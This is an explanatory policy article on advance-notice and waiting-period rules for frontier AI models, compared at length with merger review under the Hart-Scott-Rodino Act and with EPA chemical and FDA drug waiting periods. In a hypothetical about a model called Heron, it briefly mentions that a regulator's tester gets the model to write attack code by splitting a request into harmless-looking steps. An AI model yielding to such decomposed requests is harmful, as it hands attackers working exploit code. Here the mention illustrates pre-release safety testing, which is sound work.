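# Advance notice and waiting periods before frontier AI models are trained or released

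## What a notice-and-wait rule is

A notice-and-wait rule requires a company to tell a regulator what it plans to do and then wait a fixed time, during which the regulator may object. If the regulator has not responded by the end of that time, the company may go ahead. The usual American model is merger review under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. According to the think tank ITIF's *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), merging companies may typically close their deal only after 30 days, and only if the antitrust agencies have not issued a "second request".

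Applied to artificial intelligence, the rule would require a developer to file a notification and then wait for a set period before training or releasing one of the most capable models of its day. The 30-day access window in the 2026 executive order looks similar, but it is voluntary and, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

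*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version of the idea, with notice but no waiting period. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper proposed three building blocks for regulating the most capable models: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. The measures for informing regulators included mandatory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. For compliance, the paper discussed voluntary certification, penalties after the fact, and a licence that the developer must hold beforehand. A notice-and-wait rule falls between the penalties and the licence.

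### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Anderljung and colleagues added that such a model could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, but acknowledged that their definition was too loose for a statute. Legislators have therefore used a measurable quantity, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, expressed in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares a 2023 US executive order, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, with the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth as much.

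A developer can release a model through an interface or as downloadable weights. With an interface, the model stays on computers the developer controls, and customers send it requests through a chatbot or from their own software. The developer can still add a filter or switch the model off after release. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall weights after release. Weights can also leak quickly when a developer restricts who receives them. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and Anderljung and colleagues record that users had posted them on several websites within a week.

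Before either kind of release, developers usually use the model themselves, a stage called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because the system is already doing work, though only inside the organisation that built it. Staff often run versions with fewer safeguards than customers get, and may let the model change company code or launch training runs.

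CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, is the American body most likely to read a notification. Press reports from November 2026 call it CAISSI, after a change of name. By June 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its yearly allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and reported that it had no permanent leader.

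### The six parts

Any notice-and-wait rule has to specify what triggers it, what developers must file, when the waiting period starts, how long it lasts, what happens if the regulator doesn't respond, and what powers the regulator has.

The trigger is the fact that makes notification compulsory. The obvious candidate is an amount of training compute, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can check it. However, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. When algorithms improve, a developer can build a highly capable model below the threshold without having to notify the regulator. A test result showing that a model can do something dangerous is more closely tied to risk, but the developer can get that result only after training a model worth testing.

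The contents of the filing depend on when the developer sends it. A notification before training can contain only forecasts and plans. The policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* suggests that a risk assessment at that stage might include evidence of expected capabilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for evaluation and testing. A notification before release can contain test results, a description of the safeguards, and the form of release. It may also contain information worth stealing, so the regulator needs good security of its own.

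The waiting period can start when the filing arrives, when the regulator declares the filing complete, or when the regulator's staff first get access to the model. These may be weeks apart. A 30-day wait that begins with a two-page letter is far less useful to the regulator than one that begins with working access to the model. If the wait starts only when the regulator declares the filing complete, the developer can't know in advance when it will end.

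The length of a waiting period means little unless the rule also says when the period starts. The period has to be long enough for the regulator to read the notice, carry out tests and decide whether to object, because an objection after the deadline is too late.

The default on silence is what happens if the regulator says nothing before the waiting period ends. Under a notice-and-wait rule, the developer may then proceed. A rule that differs only in requiring the developer to keep waiting is an approval rule, also called licensing or preclearance.

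The last part of a notice-and-wait rule is the regulator's powers. During the wait, the regulator may be able to ask questions, test the model and object, which means extending the period, setting conditions or seeking to stop the release. An important difference between rules is whether the regulator can stop a release by its own order or has to persuade a court. After the wait, the regulator may be able to fine the developer or order the model off the market, or it may have no power at all. A rule that doesn't let the regulator object only delays the release, but the delay can still help people outside the regulator, such as the maintainers of software that the model is good at breaking into.

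### One model under four regimes

Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model called Heron. Alder's own tests show that Heron is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Alder has trained it to refuse requests for attack code, considers the safeguards adequate, and is ready to release it through an interface on 1 March. Any waiting period lasts 30 days, from 1 March to the end of 30 March. The table shows Heron under four regimes, first with a silent regulator and then with a worried one.

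| Regime | 1 March (day 1) | 30 March (day 30) | 31 March (day 31) | If the regulator is worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and release | Alder posts its safety report; the public has Heron | Public use continues | Public use continues | The regulator must act, and prove that Alder broke a legal duty |
| Notify and release | Alder files a notification; the public has Heron | Public use continues | Public use continues | The regulator must act and carries the same burden, with a fuller file |
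| Notify and wait | Alder files a notification and holds Heron back | Alder still holds Heron back | Alder may release | The regulator must object by 30 March and make whatever showing the statute demands |
| Approval | Alder applies and holds Heron back | Alder still holds Heron back | Alder still may not release | Alder must act, and prove that Heron meets the standard |

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, comes close to the first row. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. CSIS found that all nine of the state bills, international codes and industry proposals it compared include published safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks.

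If the regulator doesn't respond, notification alone changes nothing that a customer would notice, but it is useful because it gives the regulator more information. Under publish-and-release, officials learn only what Alder chose to publish, and they learn it on the same day as everyone else. A notification can include test results that would be unwise to publish, and it names a person officials can call.

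Suppose that on 20 March a tester at the regulator discovers that Heron will write working attack code if the user splits the request into harmless-looking steps. If Alder released the model on 1 March, the public has had it for nineteen days. To bring a case, the regulator must also find a breach, such as a false statement in the report or a promised test that Alder never ran. If Alder tested honestly and missed the problem, there may be no breach, which would leave the regulator without a case even though the model is dangerous. Under notice-and-wait, eleven days of the waiting period remain, counting the 20th. The regulator might need only to state its concern to extend the period, but it would probably need much more to stop the release altogether, perhaps enough to satisfy a judge. Under an approval rule, the regulator can withhold approval until Alder shows that it has fixed the fault.

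The evidence in this case is strong because the failure is reproducible. The regimes differ more when the evidence is weaker. If the tester has only a suspicion, because the model behaved oddly in a few runs and there was no time for more, an approval rule still lets the regulator hold Heron back. A notice-and-wait rule lets it do so only for as long as it has the power to extend the waiting period. Under the two regimes with immediate release, the regulator can't hold Heron back because the model is already out.

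The timing of the discovery matters as much. If the tester makes it on 10 April, the waiting period has been over for eleven days. A regulator that stayed silent during that period is then in much the same position as one that never had a waiting period, and it needs powers that work after release. An order to withdraw Heron could still do some good if people can use the model only through an interface. If Alder had released downloadable weights on 31 March, the order would affect only Alder's own copy.

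None of the four regimes, as described, covers what Alder did with Heron in February. Alder's engineers may have been using the model for weeks to write code and run experiments, and thieves can steal a model before its release. Kwon and Casper argue that frontier AI rules assume duties begin at market entry, an assumption inherited from product regulation. A waiting period tied to release makes the same assumption, unless the statute says that internal deployment also counts.

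### Between publication and approval

Under a notice-and-wait rule, as under approval, the regulator can examine a model before the public gets it. But the developer needs nobody's consent, as with self-certified publication, and the regulator must act if it wants a different outcome. *Certified Safe (2024)*, which proposes approval regulation for frontier AI, defines it by two requirements that a notice-and-wait rule lacks: explicit approval from a regulator, and experiments on the product that demonstrate its safety. The OECD describes licensing as a "go or don't go" process and urges restraint in its use because blocking entry to a market can do economic and social harm. Anderljung and colleagues likewise reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate.

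As a middle position, notice-and-wait is attractive because it lets a regulator pass most filings and concentrate on the few that look alarming. Whether this works depends on its staff. Suppose ten notifications arrive in one month at an office that can properly test three models. Under an approval rule, seven developers wait in a queue, losing money and complaining to legislators. Under a notice-and-wait rule with a 30-day wait, seven models go on the market the next day without anyone in government having examined them. This is a realistic worry for a centre with CAISI's budget. Understaffing makes an approval rule stricter but a notice-and-wait rule laxer, which counts against treating notice-and-wait as simply a milder form of approval.

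Some proposals treat notice as a first step. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting with a duty to notify the government of planned frontier training runs, then requiring a risk assessment as capabilities grow, and possibly requiring preapproval of particular runs later. It draws a comparison with high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches.

In practice, the line between waiting and approval is easy to blur, and a statute's name is little guide to which kind of rule it contains. For example, an approval rule can set a deadline after which silence counts as approval. Gov.pl's *Silent Approval Procedure* describes a Polish rule under which certain business applications count as approved if the authority neither decides nor objects in time. The European Union's Services Directive contains a similar device, tacit authorisation, which drew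 heavy criticism during drafting, including a suggestion to delete it (De Graaf and Hoogstra 2013). The version that Hillingdon Council's *Tacit consent* sets out for businesses in west London excludes applications that could affect public health, animal welfare, the environment or public safety, and public safety is the main reason people give for reviewing frontier models.

American drug law once had the same hybrid form. After a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject it. *Certified Safe* lists this short deadline among the law's weaknesses and notes that Congress extended it to 180 days in 1962.

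If a regulator stays silent throughout a waiting period of, say, 30 days, the product can go on sale under either a notice-and-wait rule or an approval rule with a deadline. The rules can still differ if the regulator wants to block the product before the period ends. Under the approval rule, it can refuse because the applicant has not shown enough, while under notice-and-wait it may have to show something itself. The default on silence and the burden of proof are therefore separate choices, which a legislature can combine in any way.

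The other way to blur the line is to let the regulator extend the wait without limit. Suppose that on 29 March the regulator sends Alder forty questions, and the statute stops the clock until the regulator is satisfied with the answers. Alder replies in April and gets twenty more. Alder now has no date on which it may release Heron without the regulator's cooperation, so it needs approval, whatever the statute calls it. A single extension of fixed length would not have this effect, because the regulator would still have to make its case by a set date or allow the release. Unlimited extension may even leave Alder worse off than an approval rule would. A refusal is a decision that a company can usually challenge in court, and some legal systems treat prolonged silence as a refusal so that the applicant has something to challenge, but a request for further information may give Alder nothing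 to appeal.

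## Merger review under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ), then wait before closing the deal. This allows the agencies to examine the merger before it happens. The Act gave them no new grounds for blocking a merger. They still apply the older Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly.

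### Why Congress wanted notice

Before 1976, companies did not have to tell the government about a merger, and officials often found out too late. When Senator Philip Hart introduced an antitrust bill in 1975, he complained that the agencies learned of pending deals from the press and might miss any merger that the Wall Street Journal missed. Wollmann recounts this remark in *How to Get Away with Merger* and adds that some rivals merged quietly on purpose, hoping their operations would be too entwined to separate by the time anyone noticed. People called these deals "midnight mergers".

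An agency could still sue after a merger, but the suit was slow and winning it might achieve little. According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, even when an agency proved that a merger was unlawful, traditional principles about court remedies often prevented a judge from undoing it, so customers bore the harm indefinitely. Supporters of advance notice compared breaking up a merged company to "trying to unscramble an omelet", a phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). Released model weights are even harder to take back, though that similarity alone doesn't settle whether a system like merger review would suit AI.

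### One deal from filing to closing

Suppose that Corrin, a maker of hospital beds, agrees in early 2026 to buy its rival Dunmore for $600 million. Whether the companies must report the deal depends mainly on its value. Wollmann gives the current minimum as $134 million and notes that much higher thresholds apply in many cases. For some deals, the companies' sales and assets also count. The FTC adjusts the figures every year in line with national output, and the 2025 minimum was $126.4 million. Most American mergers do not have to be reported. The Congressional Research Service cites an FTC analysis in which reportable deals make up around 15–20% of the total.

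Corrin and Dunmore each file a notification with both agencies on 2 March. The filings describe the companies, the deal and the industry, and the agencies generally may not make them public. Staff at both agencies read the filings, and if the deal deserves a closer look, the agencies agree which of them will investigate. They call this step clearance, meaning that one agency clears the other to investigate, not that either has approved the merger. Meanwhile, the companies may not close the deal. The first waiting period is normally 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale.

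The companies can ask for early termination of the waiting period, and they may close the deal at once if the agencies agree. This removes most of the delay for a harmless deal, but its availability depends on the agencies' policy at the time. The agencies granted 861 of 1,133 requests in fiscal 2020. They suspended the practice in February 2021 and granted none of the 780 requests filed in fiscal 2023. After resuming it in February 2025, they granted 265 of the 911 requests filed in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

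If the agencies say nothing, Corrin can complete the purchase in early April. If the investigating agency is worried, it can issue a second request, a demand for more documents and data, before the first period ends. This counts as an objection here because it extends the wait. The companies must then wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied with the request or, in a cash tender offer, 10 days after the buyer has.

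Suppose the second request arrives on 30 March and the companies need until 15 October to produce everything. The agency then has until 14 November, so a wait that started as 30 days lasts more than eight months. That is not unusual, since the FTC has estimated that a second request costs $4.3 million and takes 7.9 additional months on average, figures that Mondaq's *Merger Filing Update* repeats. The law firm Akin (2026) reports that these reviews are getting shorter in 2026.

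The new 30-day clock starts when the companies comply, so they can start it sooner by hiring more lawyers. The agency can't keep restarting the clock by asking more questions. If it could, companies would in effect need its approval to merge. This limit is awkward for the agencies when companies change a deal late. Suppose that in October Corrin offers to sell one of Dunmore's factories to address the agency's concerns. The agency's staff have documents about the original deal only, and FTC and DOJ's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) says that the agencies have no way to extend the wait to study the changed deal. They are considering whether such offers should require a new filing.

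For now, the agencies can ask for a timing agreement, in which the companies consent to wait longer than the statute requires. The companies have some reason to accept, because an agency that runs out of time may sue as a precaution, and a few more weeks of discussion can cost less than a trial.

Once the final waiting period ends, the agency must ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction if it wants to delay the closing. It can settle with the companies first, often by having them sell part of the business. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Federal Pre-Merger Review and Challenges* (2017) describes a second way to challenge a merger, before administrative law judges. Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reported in September 2026 that the FTC has since moved to bringing its merger challenges only in federal court.

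The FTC wins some merger challenges in court and loses others. In August 2025 it challenged Edwards Lifesciences' $945 million purchase of JenaValve, which would have combined the only two companies running clinical trials of a particular heart device. The judge granted an injunction and the companies abandoned the deal. The FTC lost another case that year, over the private equity firm GTCR's purchase of the medical coatings maker Surmodics. The FTC and DOJ point out that the suit still led the buyer's side to sell part of its coatings business, which they consider a better outcome than if the FTC had not sued.

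Suppose instead that nobody objected and Corrin closed the deal in April. Either agency may still challenge the merger years later, and may also challenge a deal that was too small to report. The Congressional Research Service describes such challenges as rare. They are difficult because by then the agency must separate companies that have already combined. The end of the waiting period does not settle whether a merger is legal, but in practice it usually means that the companies will stay merged.

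### Gun-jumping

A waiting period would achieve little if the buyer could run the other company while it lasted. Lawyers call it gun-jumping when merging companies act as one before the wait is over. Corrin can plan how to combine the two factories, but it can't yet set Dunmore's prices or direct its staff. Since January 2025, the maximum penalty has been $53,088 for each day of violation.

The FTC brought a large case of this kind on 7 January 2025. Verdun, an oil company under common management with another, XCL, had agreed to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion. According to the complaint, EP let XCL and Verdun take control of significant parts of its daily operations before the deal closed. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, and a judge entered the final judgment in February 2026.

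That is 0.4% of the purchase price. A buyer with a lot to gain from early control might treat a fine of that size as a business expense. At the 2025 rate, a full year of violation would cost one offender at most about $19 million. The fines work better against companies that want to avoid a public case, which probably describes most filers.

The same daily penalty applies to people who never file. Ryan Cohen, the chief executive of GameStop, agreed to pay $985,320 for failing to report a purchase of Wells Fargo shares. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued the investment firm KKR, alleging that it had altered or withheld documents in some filings and failed to make others. The alleged violations carry a maximum penalty of more than $650 million, and the case was still pending when the agencies published their latest annual report.

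The agencies generally seek no penalty from a first offender who overlooked the duty to file, files promptly after discovering the mistake and gives an acceptable explanation. They received 31 late "corrective" filings in fiscal 2025. They look for missing filings by reading the news and trade press, as they did in Senator Hart's day, and also hear from competitors and customers.

### How many deals draw a challenge

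Most deals go through without an investigation. The table gives the FTC and DOJ's count for fiscal 2025. The percentages exclude 62 reported transactions, mostly incomplete or exempt, for which the agencies could not have issued a second request or which they counted only once.

| Stage | Number | Share of eligible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reported | 2,006 | – |
| Deals eligible for a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
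| Deals that one agency took on for an initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second requests | 41 | 2.1% |
| Enforcement actions against reported deals | 16 | 0.8% |

The agencies also acted against two deals that nobody had reported, for a total of 18 actions. Five of these began as lawsuits and five as negotiated settlements. In the other eight, the companies abandoned or restructured the deal after the agency raised concerns. The share in the last row of the table is approximate because the agencies count an action in the year they first make it public, and the companies may have filed the year before.

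A challenge rate below 1% is hard to interpret. Most mergers could be harmless, companies could be dropping the worst ones before filing, or the agencies could be missing many harmful ones. Figures from the merger boom of 2021 and 2022 give some reason to take the last possibility seriously. Reported deals more than doubled, from 1,637 in fiscal 2020 to 3,520 in fiscal 2021, while second requests rose only from 48 to 66. In fiscal 2022 the agencies issued 47 second requests, or 1.6% of eligible deals, the lowest share in the decade. The additional deals may have been mostly harmless, but a fixed number of investigators would produce the same pattern, and under the Act any deal the agencies have no time to investigate closes by default.

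### What happened when Congress exempted smaller deals

A change in the reporting threshold provides better evidence of what notice achieves. In 2000 Congress raised the minimum size of a reportable deal from $15 million to $50 million (*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*). From early 2001, thousands of companies could merge without telling the agencies in advance, although the Clayton Act still applied to them. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses the change to study how companies behave when they no longer have to give notice.

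Wollmann used a commercial database of deals from 1994 to 2011 to make three comparisons at once. The first is between deals before and after the 2001 amendment. The second is between deals that became exempt and larger deals that companies still had to report. Mergers come in waves, and this comparison removes the effect of a general boom or slump. The third is between mergers of competitors, called horizontal mergers, and all other mergers. If small deals became more attractive for some ordinary reason, such as saving the $45,000 filing fee, both kinds should have increased. Escaping antitrust review should have increased mainly horizontal mergers, because only companies buying a competitor had much to fear from a review.

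Among newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and horizontal mergers, those between competitors, rose sharply. A chart reproduced in the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) shows horizontal and non-horizontal mergers in this group diverging after 2001. Wollmann estimates that there were 324 additional horizontal mergers a year and attributes effectively all of them to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. On that estimate, the prospect of having to file had deterred hundreds of mergers a year before 2001, none of which appeared in counts of second requests and lawsuits.

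Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) tests whether the estimates depend on which deals are included. Because the largest deals might be a poor comparison group for $30 million ones, Wollmann dropped every deal above $150 million, and the estimates hardly moved. They also changed little without software companies, which accounted for about a tenth of the exempt horizontal mergers. The appendix explains that Wollmann didn't just compare deals on either side of the new threshold because companies tend to choose round prices. In the data, 293 deals had a price of exactly $50 million, and only a handful had prices slightly above or below.

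The extra mergers involved about $53 billion of output over ten years, in 2018 dollars. All exempt horizontal mergers in the period, including those too small to report under either threshold, together involved about $407 billion. Wollmann puts this at about 2% of the total revenue of the sectors covered.

These numbers measure only consolidation, and a merger of competitors can cut costs as well as raise prices. Stapp (2019) raised this objection in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, while considering the method solid. The objection was fair to the paper under review, but later work has partly answered it. *Stealth Mergers* (2024), for example, reports anticompetitive effects from deals below the threshold.

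Wollmann studied American dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017. Patients need treatment several times a week and so attend a clinic nearby, so two clinics worth a few million dollars each can make up a whole local market. Buyers acquired about 4,000 clinics in that period, only around half of them in reportable deals. When a reportable purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in close to 90% of cases. For exempt purchases, the rate was near zero, even when the buyer ended up with a monopoly. Other things being equal, exemption cut the chance of enforcement by about 90%.

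Medicare sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete on quality, and quality fell after exempt purchases that greatly increased local concentration. Patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann calculates that making every purchase reportable would have produced benefits worth about $2.1 billion for $10 million in extra agency costs. The benefit figure comes from a model of the industry, and the calculation leaves out what the filings would have cost the clinics, though that cost would have to be about $2 billion to offset the benefits. It is unclear how far the result extends beyond dialysis, since few industries have markets this small or customers this vulnerable.

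In both studies the companies used an exemption that Congress had written. Companies can also structure a deal so that it does not trigger the filing requirement. The agencies reported in March 2026 that they were seeing more unreported deals that in practice remove a competitor. In a "reverse acquihire", for example, one company hires another's key employees and licenses its technology without buying the company. The second company remains separate but may no longer be able to compete. The agencies are considering whether to change their rules to cover such deals.

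### The dispute over the 2025 form

Wollmann's evidence concerns deals that companies did not report to the agencies. A separate dispute, now in its fourth year, is about how much information companies should have to provide when they do report a deal.

The FTC wrote the first filing form in 1978 and made only minor adjustments to it for more than four decades. It estimated that a filing took 37 hours to prepare on average. In 2023 it proposed 34 new categories of information, which would have raised the estimate to 144 hours. After hundreds of comments, it adopted a smaller version in October 2024, with about twenty new categories and an estimate of 105 hours. The new form required companies to explain the reasons for the deal, describe where their products overlapped and who supplied whom, and identify certain officers, directors and minority investors. All five commissioners voted for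 it. Ferguson had criticised the original proposal, but in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) he wrote that Congress "undoubtedly" gave the FTC authority to make rules about the notification.

The form took effect on 10 February 2025. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce had already sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck the form down on 12 February 2026 in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The Act lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging a merger. The court read those words as requiring the FTC to show that the new form's benefits reasonably outweighed its costs.

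The FTC had claimed that the new form would catch more illegal mergers and save staff time, but the court considered both benefits unsubstantiated. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the ruling, the FTC could not name a single illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new one would have prevented. Since 92% of reported deals never led to an investigation or a request for more information, every filer would pay for staff-time savings that could arise in at most 8% of cases. The court also faulted the FTC for not properly considering cheaper alternatives, such as voluntary submissions and more targeted second requests.

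The FTC appealed, and on 19 March the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused to keep the new form in force during the appeal. The agencies went back to the old form, though they still accept the new one. Six days later they asked the public how to improve the form and said that the FTC might write another rule regardless of the outcome in court. On 26 May the Fifth Circuit paused the appeal until 31 December 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026) reports that the FTC aims to publish any new proposal by the end of the year.

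The argument for requiring more information in the filing is that the first waiting period is short. The agencies have 30 days to pick a few dozen deals out of about two thousand, and they say a form designed in the 1970s doesn't tell them enough about modern mergers, in which investment funds may hold hidden stakes and a product still in development may matter more than current sales. A better filing might also spare some companies a second request. In its *AAI Letter re HSR Rule Litigation* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group that favours stronger enforcement, urged the FTC to pursue the appeal vigorously. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre in Oregon, had argued against the original proposal, saying that many of the requirements lacked good evidence and that the cost would act as a regressive tax on mergers, falling hardest on small deals.

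The FTC's own figures cast doubt on whether savings from fewer second requests would justify the new form. Across the 3,514 filings of fiscal 2023, the form would have cost companies about $139.3 million a year, or roughly $40,000 a filing. At $4.3 million for each second request, it would have to avert 32 a year to cover its cost through those savings alone, and the agencies issued only 37 in fiscal 2023. This leaves out the value of avoiding months of delay, which could be large for a deal worth billions, but it suggests that the case for the form depends mainly on catching bad mergers.

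The court's demand was hard to meet, because an agency that overlooked a harmful merger due to a thin filing may never learn of its mistake. Still, an agency could study completed deals for harm, as Wollmann did for dialysis, and the FTC had no such study of mergers reported on the old form. Wollmann's results can't substitute for one, because they show the value of a filing over no filing. If anything, the high enforcement rate for reportable dialysis deals suggests that the old form was adequate in at least one industry.

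Another remedy for a rushed first review would be to lengthen it. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it adopted the form, argued that Congress had chosen 30 days when the agencies received far fewer and simpler filings, and a 2022 bill would have extended the period to 120 days for most deals. That would delay every harmless merger unless the agencies readily granted early termination. Matching the filing to the deal would be less burdensome. Wollmann suggests a simpler disclosure for small mergers, and in March 2026 the agencies asked whether companies could safely skip parts of the form for some kinds of deal.

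## Waiting periods for new chemicals and first drug trials

Two other American waiting periods apply to products that could injure people, so they are closer to the case of an AI model than merger review, which examines a deal. A manufacturer must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and a drug developer must file with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 30 days before first giving an experimental drug to people. If the FDA does not respond in that time, the developer may proceed. Chemical makers could also proceed without a response from the EPA until Congress changed the rule in 2016.

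### New chemicals before 2016

Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applies to chemicals that are not yet on EPA's inventory of substances in commerce. A company that filed a notice for a new solvent on 1 March 2010 could start production 90 days later, on 30 May, unless EPA acted first. EPA could extend the wait by up to 90 days for good cause, but it had to publish its reasons, and the company could challenge the extension in court.

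EPA's power to object was weak. Under the law of the time, set out in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011), EPA could propose an order against the solvent if it had too little information to judge the chemical and thought it might pose an unreasonable risk. It had to do so at least 45 days before the wait ended, here by 15 April. The company then had 30 days to object, and an objection that gave specific grounds stopped the order from taking effect. Unless the objection persuaded EPA, the agency had to ask a federal judge for an injunction, as the antitrust agencies do in a merger case. The test was not demanding, since the judge had to grant the injunction if the information was insufficient and the risk possible. But EPA had to choose its targets in the first 45 days and be ready to litigate.

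According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made formal risk determinations on about 20% of submissions before 2016. It dropped the other 80% from review, and companies could then make and sell those chemicals, whether EPA had dropped them because they looked harmless or because other submissions were more pressing.

### The 2016 amendment

The Lautenberg Act of 2016 kept the 90-day period and the possible 90-day extension, but a company may now start production only after EPA has reviewed its notice and made a finding about the chemical. Under the current text of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a finding that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" lets the company start at once, even if some of the 90 days remain. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or ban the chemical. It must also issue an order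 if it has too little information to judge, if the chemical may pose an unreasonable risk, or if large quantities will reach people or the environment. The company can no longer cancel an order by objecting to it.

If EPA misses the deadline, it must still make the finding, and the company has to keep waiting until it does. EPA must also refund the company's fee, unless the company caused the delay. Section 5 therefore now requires approval, although the law still calls the filing a notice.

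The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured how long the reviews took. The table gives its figures from *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), grouped by the year EPA completed the review. The last column covers notices for microbes, which EPA handles through a separate process under the same law.

| Year | New chemicals: 90 days or less | New chemicals: 181 days or more | Microbes: 90 days or less |
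|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 53% | 93% |
| 2018 | 3% | 89% | 73% |
| 2019 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8% | 70% | 92% |
| 2021 | 6% | 71% | 97% |
| 2022 (to 16 May) | 0% | 90% | 65% |

GAO's data start when the amendment took effect, so they include no comparable figures for the old law. In 2016, 66% of reviews finished on time, but that figure covers only the last 192 days of the year, which was too short a time for many slow reviews to finish.

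The backlog remains large. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, counted 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May 2026, of which 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had been waiting for more than a year (*The TSCA Backlog*, 2026). The law firm Beveridge & Diamond put the whole section 5 backlog at 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January (*TSCA Mid-Year Update*, 2026). Companies account for some of the delay. Of the 427 notices pending on 1 April 2025, 136 were waiting for companies to send information or sign an order.

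EPA disputes that it missed these deadlines. Its regulations let a company voluntarily suspend the 90-day clock, and EPA told GAO that it had obtained a suspension in almost every late case. EPA had used its formal power to extend the period only once since 2016, because of a government shutdown. A formal extension requires published reasons and can be challenged in court, while a suspension needs only the company's consent. The company has little reason to refuse, since it can't start production when the 90 days end anyway. Merging companies that sign a timing agreement are in a stronger position, because they could otherwise close their deal. In December 2024, EPA made informal suspensions longer than the previous 15 days, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

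The waiting period also starts later than the filing date. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) explains that EPA first screens each notice for completeness and starts the period only once the notice passes.

### Why the reviews are late

EPA mainly blames a lack of resources. The amendment required it to make about five times as many findings, while its funding for the programme stayed roughly level for six years. In June 2022 its New Chemicals Division had two human health assessors, whose work is critical to completing a review. EPA also says companies often send information late, which can force staff to redo a risk assessment and add months to the review.

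Manufacturers agree that EPA has too few staff but also complain about the reviewers' expertise. Of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed for its 2025 report, 16 had experienced delays, and six said the process gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. Industry groups had earlier told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so a slow review can prolong people's exposure to the older product. This is a fair objection to any rule that delays new products while old ones stay on sale, though its strength depends on how often the new chemical is safer.

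An environmental health group told GAO that companies could shorten the reviews by sending complete information at the start. It also thought speed was the wrong measure for a law meant to ensure that chemicals are thoroughly evaluated before they are sold. The watchdog group PEER worries that pressure for speed is already affecting the findings. It contends that EPA managers have altered risk assessments to get chemicals onto the market, according to Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process*.

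GAO put more weight on management than EPA did. In 2023, GAO faulted EPA for poor workforce planning, and in 2025 it found that EPA's New Chemicals Division did not follow most of 13 recommended management practices. In *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, Borst (2025) described GAO's 2025 report as siding with the manufacturers.

The microbe column in the table suggests that a duty to make a finding on every product does not by itself make reviews late. But EPA completed only 13 to 40 microbe reviews a year and cleared nearly all the microbes without restrictions, so these reviews may have been easier. For ordinary chemicals, making five times as many findings on a flat budget would probably have produced a queue however well EPA was managed.

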